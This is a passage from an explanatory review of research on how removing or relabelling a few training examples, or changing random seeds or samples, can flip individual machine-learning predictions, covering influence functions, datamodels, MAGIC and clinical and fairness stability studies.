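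Yang, Xu and Yu also compared BERT features with word counts on the same test cases, which cannot be done with the means from the removal study. Models with BERT features typically needed more training points relabelled before a prediction flipped, and Yang, Xu and Yu take this as a sign of greater robustness.

### Noisy labels make flip sets smaller

Errors in the training labels can make individual predictions much easier to flip while average accuracy hardly changes. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately gave some of the training images the wrong label:

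| Share of wrong labels | Mean number of relabelled examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 444 |
| 10% | 82 |
| 20% | 38 |
| 30% | 19 |

Over the same range, accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.79.

A likely explanation is that random label errors shrink the margins without moving many cases across the threshold. Suppose that 99% of the X-rays with certain features show a disease. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, about 70% of those X-rays will be labeled "disease". A well-calibrated model will still predict the disease, but its margin will fall from 0.49 to about 0.20. The search method may also account for part of the drop from 444 to 82, because it overestimates the size of flip sets most when the model is very confident, as it can be with clean labels.

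In another experiment, Yang, Xu and Yu raised the share of wrong labels as high as 90%. The mean set size fell until half the labels were wrong, then rose again. This makes sense because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, but a model trained on labels that are wrong 90% of the time learns the opposite rule.

Yang, Xu and Yu suggest using flip-set size as a measure of robustness alongside accuracy. It reveals damage that accuracy misses, but analysts need a baseline to interpret it. Mean sizes ranged from 49 to 139 on text and loan data without added noise, so an analyst who found a mean of 82 on a new dataset could not tell from that figure whether the labels were noisy.

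A flip set can consist mostly of correctly labelled examples. Yang, Xu and Yu reversed 30% of the training labels on three tasks, then searched for flip sets for the test cases that the resulting model got wrong. For hate speech, about 87% of the examples in the relabelling sets had reversed labels. The share was about 38% for movie reviews and about 34% for loans, the latter barely above the 30% expected from picking training examples at random. Removal sets were larger, but for loans a greater share of their examples, about 63%, had reversed labels.

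Sometimes a single mislabeled training text is enough to flip a prediction. With about 1,000 of the 9,632 hate-speech labels reversed, the model classified the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. Correcting the label of one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE", would have fixed this. Yang, Xu and Yu say such training texts closely resemble the test cases, but these two seem to have little in common.

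Flip sets can also point to a systematic bias in the labels. In the loan data, Yang, Xu and Yu gave 40% of the applicants an arbitrary tag, then falsely labeled 90% of the creditworthy applicants in that group as defaulters. These mislabeled applicants made up on average 60% of the flip set when the model misclassified a tagged applicant, compared with 23% when it misclassified an untagged one.

### Datamodels and image classifiers

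Influence functions assume that training has a single optimum, which is not true of neural networks. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this assumption by training a very large number of networks with different examples missing and observing the results.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They then recorded each network's margin on a given test image. A *datamodel* for that test image is a linear function fitted to these records:

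predicted margin = *θ*<sub>0</sub> + the sum of *θ*<sub>j</sub> over all training images *j* that the network saw

The weight *θ*<sub>j</sub> estimates how much training image *j* adds to the margin. The fitting procedure penalises large weights in a way that sets many weights to exactly zero, since most training images have little effect on the margin for any particular test image.

Training these networks takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one high-end graphics processor, so a machine with eight such processors could train all 300,000 in about a week. The same networks can be used for all 10,000 test images.

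This simple function describes the training of a neural network surprisingly well. For new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, from the full training set. This is a very different change from the random halves used to fit the function, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was still 0.96. On a dataset of satellite photographs it was 0.90. The predictions also carried over, with some loss of accuracy, to a larger type of network than the one used to produce the datamodels.

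To estimate a test image's data support, the smallest removal that makes retrained networks misclassify it on average, Ilyas and colleagues used the weights to guide a search:

1. Remove the 10 training images with the largest weights, train 20 networks on the rest, and average their margins on the test image.
2. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80 and so on, up to 1,280.
3. Interpolate between these results to find the number of removals at which the average margin reaches zero.
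4. Add 20% to that number, remove that many images, and retrain to check.

Without the extra 20%, only 67% of the test images were actually misclassified after the removal, and with it 92% were.

Ilyas and colleagues applied this to 300 random test images. For about half of them, the estimated data support was at most 250 training images, or 0.5% of the training set. For more than a quarter it was under 100, and for a fifth it was under 40. Elsewhere, the paper puts the figure for half of the images at under 200 and does not explain the difference. The extra 20% might account for most of it, since 200 plus 20% is 240.

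Data support differs slightly from flip-set size. If networks trained on the full data already get an image wrong on average, its data support is zero, although no prediction has flipped. At 93% accuracy, such images could make up several percent of the total. The average margin can also be below zero when most of the networks are right, because a few very negative margins can outweigh many slightly positive ones.

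Ilyas and colleagues also relabelled the same highly weighted training images with the incorrect class that the networks scored highest for the test image. For half of the test images, relabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction, about a seventh of the number needed for removal. The weights describe the effect of removing an image, so a search designed for relabelling might need even fewer.

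### Why these sizes are upper bounds

A set confirmed by retraining gives only an upper bound on the flip-set size, because neither search tries every smaller set. Both rank examples individually and take them from the top, so they might miss a smaller combination that includes lower-ranked examples. A candidate set that hasn't been checked by retraining doesn't give an upper bound.

The bounds can be very loose. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their search with other ways of ranking the training images: similarity in the network's internal representation, influence functions applied to the network's last layer, and TracIn, which tracks each example's effect through training. With the best of these, one would have to remove more than 600 images to get a fifth of the test images wrong, compared with 40 using datamodels. Using only the older methods would have made the predictions look about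 fifteen times as robust. There is no reason to think datamodels have reached the true minimum either.

Researchers now use this kind of removal to compare methods for tracing predictions to training data. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) measure how sensitive predictions are to removing the examples that each method ranks highest. They argue that adding up individual scores ignores the overlap between similar examples, and they propose a score for whole sets instead.

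### Single labels in small neural networks

When the change is very small, researchers can test every possibility. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) did this in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* for feedforward neural networks (simple networks in which signals pass from layer to layer) on three small datasets about people. They relabelled each eligible training example in turn, retrained the network, and checked whether its prediction for a given person changed. Relabelling one example was enough to flip the prediction in 3 of 10 test cases on salaries (30%), 24 of 121 on students (20%), and 38 of 182 on German credit applicants (21%).

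Kim and colleagues were looking for the effects of biased labels, so they filtered the test cases instead of sampling them at random, and relabelled only some of the training examples, such as those of people in the same protected group as the test case. Searching all the training labels would have found at least as many flips for the same test cases.

Kim and colleagues also developed a faster search, which ranks the training labels by the average of two scores. The first comes from linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and uses the weights to measure how much each label matters. The second measures how similarly the network's hidden units respond to the training example and to the test case. On the three small datasets, this search found a flip for 61 of the 65 test cases that had one, while random relabelling found 31. The search took about 4 seconds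 per test case on the student data. Standard influence-function software took roughly 1 to 70 hours, so they left it out of the comparison.

On four larger datasets, the search was allowed to relabel at most 0.1% of the training examples. It found a way to flip the prediction for 9% to 22% of the 200 test cases in each dataset, including some far from the decision threshold. Random relabelling flipped 2.5% to 7.5%. Relabelling this few examples could flip at least as many predictions as the search found, and probably more.

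However, the search counts a flip as soon as one retrained network gives a different answer, and on the larger datasets it makes up to ten attempts for each number of relabelled examples. Ilyas and colleagues instead averaged over 20 networks for every set they removed. Some of the flips that Kim and colleagues found may therefore disappear if the network is retrained on the same altered data.

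## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Most searches for a flip set estimate the effect of removing each training example individually, then add up the estimates. In logistic regression, the individual estimates are usually good, and most of the error comes from adding them. For neural networks, researchers dispute even the individual estimates, partly because two training runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of removing any one example.

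### Removing large groups

Influence functions assume a small change to the training data, so there was little reason to expect them to work when a quarter of it was removed. Koh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. They chose groups that should make the estimates fail, such as clusters of similar examples, or the examples with the largest estimated influence on one test case. Groups of this second kind are much like the candidate sets in a search for flips.

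The estimates still ranked the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. But the estimated sizes of the effects were often badly wrong, and nearly always too small except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test case.

The estimates are better for choosing which examples to remove than for deciding how many. If they understate the effect of removing examples, a search will select more than it needs, and removing them should be more than enough to flip the prediction. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments with tweets, removing some of the candidate sets did not flip it.

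The theory is also less reassuring than the experiments. Koh and colleagues could prove underestimation only in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, and even then only up to an error that shrinks as regularisation gets stronger. On artificial data, they constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton approximation had opposite signs. They leave unexplained why the estimates do so much better on real datasets. They also point out that the bias reverses when someone adds examples instead of removing them, so the estimates tend to be too large.

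### Training examples that mask each other

Correcting every estimate for leverage does not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues studied linear regression, where this correction makes the effect of each single removal exact, and proved that taking the examples with the largest effects can still miss the most influential pair. One reason is what they call amplification. If a training set contains *c* identical copies of an example, each with leverage *h*, then removing all of them has

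*c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*)

times the effect of removing one. For two copies with leverage 0.1, this ratio is 2.25. With leverage 0.4 it is 6, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches 0.5.

A training set of nine one-word film reviews shows how this misleads a search. Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight by least squares, with labels of +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and a penalty of 0.5 times the squared weight. Each word's weight is then the number of positive reviews containing it minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number containing it plus 0.5. "Turgid" occurs in two reviews, both negative, so its weight is −2/2.5, or −0.8. "Slow" occurs in four positive reviews and three negative ones, so its weight is 1/7.5, or about 0.133. A test review that contains both words scores about −0.667, so the classifier predicts "negative".

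| Reviews removed | Weight of "turgid" | Weight of "slow" | Score of the test review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.800 | +0.133 | −0.667 |
| One "turgid" | −0.667 | +0.133 | −0.533 |
| Both "turgid" | 0 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| One negative "slow" | −0.800 | +0.308 | −0.492 |
| Two negative "slow" | −0.800 | +0.545 | −0.255 |
| Three negative "slow" | −0.800 | +0.889 | +0.089 |

The flip-set size is 2, because removing both "turgid" reviews flips the prediction and no single removal does. But removing one of them raises the score by only 0.133, while removing a negative "slow" review raises it by 0.174. A search that goes down the ranking therefore starts with the "slow" reviews and has to remove all three to flip the prediction. The "turgid" reviews rank low because either one alone is enough to keep the word's weight strongly negative. Each has leverage 0.4, so removing both has exactly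 six times the effect of removing one, as the formula gives.

The opposite, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation, can also happen. Two examples may each raise the score when removed alone, yet raise it less when removed together than one of them does by itself. Once the model has adjusted to the loss of the first, removing the second may lower the score.

A partial remedy is to refit the model after every removal and rank the remaining examples again. Hu and colleagues compared this adaptive search with a one-pass search on a linear regression for the strength of concrete, a logistic regression, and a small neural network for handwritten digits. On average, the sets found by the adaptive search were more influential at every size they tried. But it requires one refit per removal, and a bad first choice can't be undone. On the nine reviews, it would also remove the three "slow" ones.

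Hu and colleagues credit the one-pass search to Broderick, Giordano and Meager, who asked in a 2020 paper when dropping a little data can make a big difference, and applied the method to published economic studies, including work on microcredit. In those studies, removing data may flip a conclusion, such as the sign of an estimated effect, and the adding-up problem is the same. At about the same time as Hu and colleagues, Huang, Burt and colleagues examined the method's failures in linear regression in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), by comparing the approximations with the exact effect of removal. Other algorithms offer guarantees for the number of removals needed to flip the sign of a regression coefficient, but according to Hu and colleagues they work only in narrow settings, such as models with very few variables.

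### The dispute over neural networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in a 2021 paper that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and again by the effect of retraining without them. The two rankings agreed poorly, and how well they agreed depended heavily on the training settings.

Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that retraining was the wrong comparison and proposed another, the *proximal Bregman response function*. Roughly, it describes how a trained network would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters, and its outputs on the training data, close to what they were. An influence estimate could approximate that change well but still be a poor guide to the result of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues therefore concede the main point about flips, since a flip is by definition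 a result of retraining.

The most detailed account of what goes wrong comes from Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023). They went through five assumptions behind the estimates and found that four of them cause less trouble than one might expect:

- *The objective is convex.* It isn't for neural networks, but they proved that a weaker condition is enough. If the Hessian has an inverse at a point where the gradient is zero, then a slightly altered objective also has such a point nearby, and the influence function approximates it.
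- *The Hessian is safe to invert.* In their image network the most negative curvature was about −5, and the usual remedy of adding a little curvature would have needed far more than the network's regularisation of about 0.0001. Restricting the calculation to the directions of strongest curvature avoids this.
- *The path of training doesn't matter.* Retraining may never reach the nearby point that the influence function describes. Following the parameters through training deals with this.
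- *The effects of separate training steps add up.* TracIn, the method that tracks examples through training, relies on this. But if one step changes, every later step starts from a different place, and TracIn's formula leaves that out. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term.

The fifth assumption is that a small change in the weight of an example leads to a proportionally small change in the final parameters. Here they found a real limit. If *ε* is the change in weight and *Σ* is the sum of the learning rates (the step sizes) over all the steps so far, the gap between the original and the altered parameters is at most

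*Cε* · *Σ* · (1 + e<sup>2*AΣ*</sup>)

where *C* and *A* are constants that depend on the loss. When 2*AΣ* goes from 1 to 10, the exponential term goes from about 2.7 to about 22,000. This is only an upper bound, and a pessimistic one, but in tests with BERT and an image network they also found that the estimates lost accuracy as training went on, even with all randomness fixed. They conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a limited number of further training steps on altered data, which is much less than a full retraining.

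### Runs that differ by chance

Seed variation also makes the estimates less reliable, and a better formula for the average effect would not fix this. Suppose deleting an example shifts the average score on a test case by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. By the usual sample-size formula, an analyst would need about 1,570 runs with the example and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. If the shift were as large as the standard deviation, 16 runs of each kind would be enough.

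Influence scores computed from a single run are subject to this noise. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. The image that came first in one run got a high influence score in that run and a much lower one in the other, where it came second. They also repeated training with many seeds and selected the influential examples each time. For influence functions, TracIn and a related method called TRAK, the selections overlapped little from seed to seed.

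Panda and colleagues define influence differently. Their definition compares many models trained on the full data with many trained without a certain example, using some output on the test case, such as the loss. The example is influential if a statistical test can easily tell the two sets of outputs apart. In the simplest case, both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, and the influence *μ* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A test that falsely detects a removal 5% of the time will detect a real one 6% of the time when *μ* is 0.1, 26% when it is 1, and 91% when it is 3.

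A single number can't describe every case. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in only one run out of ten, which gives the same average effect. Someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best should care more about the second. The researchers argue that *μ* is still enough in practice because training consists of many similar small steps, whose combined effect approaches a bell curve for much the same reason that sums of random numbers do.

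Measuring *μ* directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE method estimates it from one run. At each step, it compares the gradient for the test case with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that does not. The examples it selected overlapped much more between seeds than those selected by the older methods. This overlap doesn't show that the selections are accurate, since a method that always selected the same wrong examples would overlap perfectly. A large *μ* also doesn't imply that the prediction flips. If every model trained on the full data gives a case a score of about 0.99, and every model trained without the example gives it about 0.95, the two collections are easy to tell apart but the prediction never changes.

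### Following one training run backwards

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead fix the randomness. Every retraining starts from the same parameters and goes through the data in the same order, so any difference in the result comes from the change in the data. They ask how one particular model would have turned out if certain examples had been missing.

Each training update depends on the previous parameters and on the weights of the examples in the current batch. MAGIC starts from the loss on the test case and works backward through these updates. At each step, it calculates how the final loss would change if each example had slightly more or less weight, including the effects on all later steps. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each example's weight, which older methods only approximate for neural networks. Predicting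 the effect of removing an example still requires extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight to its complete removal.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by retraining many times, each time without a random 1% of the training examples, and comparing predicted with actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned (trained further) on instructions, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, which matters for comparing a change with a margin. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

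Two later papers give a more mixed picture. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with MAGIC, evaluated the method again over several seeds. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch.

| Study | Training that MAGIC followed | Rank correlation with retraining |
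|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 (1% removed) |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | 0.97 (1% removed) |
| Chen and colleagues | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 (1% removed), 0.78 (5% removed) |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a small language model on short stories | above 0.99 (1% and 5% removed) |
| Lee and colleagues | Small language model, the whole run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 and 0.22 (two seeds) |
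| Lee and colleagues | Somewhat larger language model, stretches of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |

In the long training run, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10<sup>53</sup>, and nearly 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Lee and colleagues capped the growth to get finite scores, but these were hardly better than chance. This fits the analysis by Schioppa and colleagues, which shows that small changes can grow exponentially during training. MAGIC's successes so far come from comparatively short training runs, and a high correlation in one setting doesn't guarantee a high correlation in another.

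Even a perfect forecast for one training run may be little help in predicting the next. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09). But in every run they examined, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

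MAGIC also takes a lot of computation when there are many test cases, because each case requires three to five times as much as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduced this by measuring combinations of test cases and inferring the separate scores. With 50 backward passes for 500 cases, the correlation for 1% removals was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the short stories. These correlations were higher than those of the other low-computation methods they tried, but far lower than those of the full calculation.

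These experiments don't directly test whether the estimates can predict flips. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images whose effects partly cancel. The images in a flip set all shift the prediction in the same direction, so removing them has a larger effect and the estimates must extrapolate further. Like Koh and Liang's test, the experiments also measured the loss rather than the predicted class.

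### What can establish a flip

Only retraining can confirm a flip, however good the estimate is. One retraining is enough for logistic regression trained to its optimum. For a neural network, one retraining with the randomness fixed confirms the flip only for that run. Drawing a conclusion about the learning algorithm requires many runs with and without the candidate set. The share of runs that predict each class has to change by more than chance would explain.

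A search that finds no flip set establishes much less. In the example with the nine reviews, plain influence functions estimate that removing a "turgid" review raises the score by 0.080 and removing a negative "slow" review raises it by 0.151. All five estimates add up to 0.613, which is less than the margin of 0.667, so the search that Yang and colleagues use would stop without a candidate set, even though removing two reviews flips the prediction. Removing each review and each pair in turn would reveal this after at most 45 retrainings. With 1,000 training examples, ruling out every flip set of up to three would take about 167 million retrainings, so in practice only a mathematical proof can show that no small flip set exists.

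## How often do ordinary changes to the data flip predictions?

Most changes to a training set are made for reasons unrelated to any particular prediction. For example, an applicant withdraws consent, a clerk deletes incomplete records, or a hospital retrains its model on this year's patients. In published experiments, such changes usually left most predicted classes the same. However, two models trained on different samples of the same population often disagree on cases near the decision threshold.

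### Removing one person

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, argue that a decision is arbitrary if it depends on whether one unrelated person happened to be in the training data. They measure this for a test case by the largest change that any single removal can make to the probability of any predicted class:

max<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> | *P*<sub>*S*</sub>(*k*) − *P*<sub>*S* without *i*</sub>(*k*) |

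Here *P*<sub>*S*</sub>(*k*) is the probability, over the randomness of training, that a model trained on *S* puts the test case in class *k*. If training involves no randomness, the measure is 1 if some single removal flips the prediction and 0 otherwise.

Black and Fredrikson trained neural networks on five datasets: German credit applicants, census records (to predict income), brain recordings (to detect seizures), photographs of clothing, and pairs of face photographs (to decide whether both show the same person). All networks in an experiment used the same initial parameters and random seeds, and the researchers switched off the small random variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Trying every removal would have taken too long, so they removed 100 randomly drawn examples one at a time (50 for the faces) and retrained after each.

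At least one of these removals flipped the prediction for about 7% of the credit applicants, 10% of the people in the census data and 77% of the face pairs. Every removal flipped at least one prediction. Removing a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry flipped 603 income predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree, whom the network had placed in the higher income class with a confidence of 0.87. Linear models trained on the same data had far fewer flips, except on the faces.

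These percentages count everyone whose prediction flipped after any of the 100 removals, so they overstate the usual effect of a single removal. If each person in the 10% flipped only once, the average removal flipped just 0.1% of the income predictions. The percentages also understate how many people's predictions would flip after at least one of the possible removals, because Black and Fredrikson tried only 100 of about 15,000.

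The figure for faces is the least certain because the program formed new pairs of photographs during training, which added randomness that the fixed seeds did not fully control. When Black and Fredrikson used a smaller, fixed set of pairs, they found similar behaviour but lower accuracy.

The other experiments may also have included some randomness despite their fixed seeds. A shuffling routine that receives 799 examples instead of 800 will generally put them in a different order, even from the same seed, so removing an example can also change the order of training. Black and Fredrikson found that training with 100 new seeds flipped more predictions than the removals did on the clothing and credit data, but fewer on the income and seizure data. A new order alone would be unlikely to flip more predictions than a new seed, which changes both the order and the initial parameters, so at least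 some of the income and seizure flips probably came from the missing person's data.

### Deletion, resampling and new seeds compared

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, avoided the effect of example order by using all the training examples at every step. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. They then changed one thing at a time, retrained, and counted how many test predictions differed from those of the original network. Except where indicated in the table, each retrained network started from the same parameters as the original.

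| Change | Average share of test predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the training set | 4.9% |
| New initial parameters, same data | 4.6% |
| Random relabelling of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples | 3.7% |
| Addition of new examples, about 5% to 20% of the training set | 2.2% |
| Random deletion of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples | 1.9% |

Kostrzewa and Zięba do not separate the three amounts of deletion, so 1.9% is an average over quite different changes. Even so, if an organisation deleted a few percent of its records and retrained with a new seed, the seed would probably change more predictions than the deletion would.

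The figures are not flip rates, because they compare each retrained network with the original rather than with another retrained network, but they still put an upper limit on the flip rate. With two classes, two networks can disagree about a case only if exactly one of them differs from the original, so two bootstrap networks would disagree on at most 9.8% of cases on average.

Individual people can also face very different risks when the average is 4.9%. Kostrzewa and Zięba studied how often *counterfactual explanations*, which tell someone what they would have to change to get a better decision, still work after the model changes. With a standard method that makes no allowance for future changes to the model, only 52% of the advice on the credit data still worked, averaged over eight kinds of change, even though each kind changed no more than 5% of ordinary test predictions on average.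 This is probably because the method moves people only just past the decision threshold, where their margins are tiny. Advice from another method required changes about twice as large and nearly always still worked.

### Training on a new sample

A hospital that had recruited different patients would have a completely different training set. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume imitated this with simulated patients whose true risk they knew. They trained each kind of model 100 times, using a new sample of patients each time, first with samples of 500 and then with samples of 5,000, and compared the predictions for the same 10,000 test cases. They also kept one training set of each size and changed only the random seed.

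For each test case, the researchers computed the flip rate, which is the share of model pairs that disagree, and the *spread*, which is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the predicted risks. If 30 of 100 models predict "treat" and 70 do not, then 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 42%.

The table gives the averages for test cases with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the decision threshold of about 0.53. Miller and Blume trained logistic regression both with a standard solver, which finds the optimum, and with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters from small random batches of examples.

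| Model | Training cases | Spread, new data | Spread, new seed only | Flip rate, new data | Flip rate, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 500 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.275 | 0.059 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
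| Two-layer network | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.398 | 0.062 |
| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.155 | 0.069 |

With 500 training cases, the network's predicted risk for the same patient typically spanned 49 percentage points, compared with 26 for logistic regression with the standard solver. About 40% of pairs of networks disagreed about the decision. Both models were about 73% accurate.

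Miller and Blume claim in their abstract that for models with very many parameters, chance in training alone can cause as much variation as resampling the whole training set. Their figures support this only in part. For the network with 500 training cases, changing only the seed gives a spread of 0.137, little more than a quarter of the spread with new data. With 5,000 cases it is 60%, which fits the claim better. The two spreads are closest in the table, at 0.105 against 0.114, for logistic regression with random batches, a model with only six parameters. Different seeds change that model only because training stops before it settles at the optimum, so the training method matters as well as the number of parameters.

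As the training set grows, the seed accounts for a larger share of the network's spread. Ten times as much data reduced the spread from new data by a factor of 3.2 for both the network and logistic regression with the standard solver. This is almost exactly √10, the factor by which sampling error usually shrinks. The network's seed-only spread fell by a factor of only 1.5. When a network is trained on a very large dataset, the seed may therefore cause much of the remaining disagreement.

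When only the seed changed, the network's flip rate didn't fall with more data. This is probably because each small training set has its own accidental errors that push many predictions well away from the threshold. A new seed then rarely flips them, but a new sample of patients would. Retraining with different seeds on one small dataset can therefore make predictions look more dependable than they are.

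### Clinical models and sample size

Researchers usually have one dataset and do not know anyone's true risk. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends drawing at least 200 bootstrap samples and repeating every step of model building, including the choice of variables, on each one. The analyst then compares each patient's predictions from these models with the original prediction.

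Riley and Collins built regression models to predict which heart-attack patients would die within 30 days. They used the records of 40,830 patients from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of heart-attack treatments, about 7% of whom died in that time. The models used seven variables, such as age and blood pressure, and were fitted to either all the patients or a random subset.

| Patients used for training | Deaths among them | Average difference between original and bootstrap predictions |
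|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | 0.03 |
| 752 | 53 | 0.019 |
| 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.0027 |

The differences again shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes about four times as many patients. For some people, the differences are much larger than average. With 300 patients, someone whose original predicted risk was 0.5 could get a prediction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 from the bootstrap models.

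The sample of 752 was the minimum under a formula that Riley and Collins helped develop. The formula is meant to limit overfitting and estimate the overall risk precisely, but it does not guarantee stable predictions for individuals. Even with this sample, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.4 had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6.

The difference between average and individual predictions is clearer in their simulation, where half of the population has the outcome. They trained 1,000 models on separate samples of 100 people. For 95% of the models, the average predicted risk was between 0.42 and 0.58, close to the true rate of 0.5. Yet for one randomly selected person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. At a threshold of 0.5, that person's classification would depend largely on which 100 people were in the training sample.

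Modelling choices can add to the instability. When Riley and Collins trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the same 752 heart-attack patients with the software's default settings, the average difference between original and bootstrap predictions was 0.047. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced it to 0.019, the same as for regression. In another test, they followed the common practice of setting aside some patients, in this case 300, to correct the forest's probabilities. With only 452 patients left for growing the trees, the average difference rose to 0.045.

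### Wide spreads without flips

A prediction can vary widely between models without flipping. If 100 models give a patient risks between 0.55 and 0.95, they all make the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. If they give risks between 0.49 and 0.51, they may split evenly.

If the whole 95% range lies on one side of the threshold, at most 2.5% of the models can be on the other side. The flip rate is then at most about 2 × 0.025 × 0.975, or 0.049, however wide the range is.

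In Miller and Blume's simulation, a wider spread sometimes came with a lower flip rate. With 500 training cases, the two-layer network had a spread of 0.41 and a flip rate of 0.02 for test cases with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3. With 5,000 training cases, logistic regression with the standard solver had a spread of 0.08 and a flip rate of 0.10 for true risks between 0.4 and 0.5. The network's predictions were centred far below the threshold, while those of the logistic regression were close to it.

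Miller and Blume also used the GUSTO-I records, again with 100 retrainings and training sets of 500 or 5,000 patients. They set the threshold at about 0.07, close to the overall death rate. The neural networks' predictions varied much more than those of logistic regression, mostly among high-risk patients. Much of this variation did not affect the decision, because the predicted risks remained above 0.07. Riley and Collins's patient, whose predicted risk ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, would also stay above this threshold.

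*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* describes a model that identifies children at high risk of later mental health problems. A child with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a bootstrap range of 0.10 to 0.30. The whole range was above the threshold of 0.08, so the child stayed in the high-risk group.

This stability depends on the threshold. If doctors also used the heart-attack model to choose patients for a more dangerous treatment, with a threshold of 0.4, the patient whose predicted risk ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 could easily get a different decision from a different model. A wide range also matters when doctors use the predicted risk itself, since a patient would probably think differently about a 20% risk of death than about a 60% risk.

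### When the models split evenly

High flip rates are common in some datasets used to study fairness. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured *self-consistency*, which is one minus the flip rate. They drew 101 bootstrap samples from each training set, trained a model on each sample, and repeated this for ten train-test splits.

In COMPAS, a dataset researchers use to predict whether people will reoffend, about half of the people in the test data had a flip rate above 0.3 with random forests, which means that at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the flip rate was close to 0.5, so the models split almost evenly. Part of this disagreement may come from the random choices that random forests make during training, rather than from changes to the data. Predictions were steadier on the census income data, where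 most people had a flip rate below 0.1, although the rates were generally higher for men than for women.

Combining the models by majority vote doesn't solve the problem for people on whom the models split almost evenly. A vote of 51 to 50 still produces an answer, but a few different samples could reverse it. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system *abstain*, or give no prediction, when the models disagree too much. In their main experiments, it gave a prediction only if self-consistency was at least 0.75, which requires about 85% of the models to agree. With random forests on COMPAS, it would have abstained for almost half of the people.

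On the census data, the average error was close to 40% for the people the system refused to classify and 8% for those it classified. Single random forests had a 17% error across everyone. These figures are consistent with the system refusing roughly a quarter of the cases. The refused cases were much harder to predict as well as less stable, and a single model would have classified all of them.

Cooper and colleagues also tried a version in which each of the 101 models was a majority vote of many models. The votes agreed more often than single models did, so the system abstained on fewer people, but the error among those it classified rose from 8% to 14%. Self-consistency does not depend on the true label, so a prediction can have a flip rate of zero and be wrong every time.

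## Does high average accuracy protect individual predictions?

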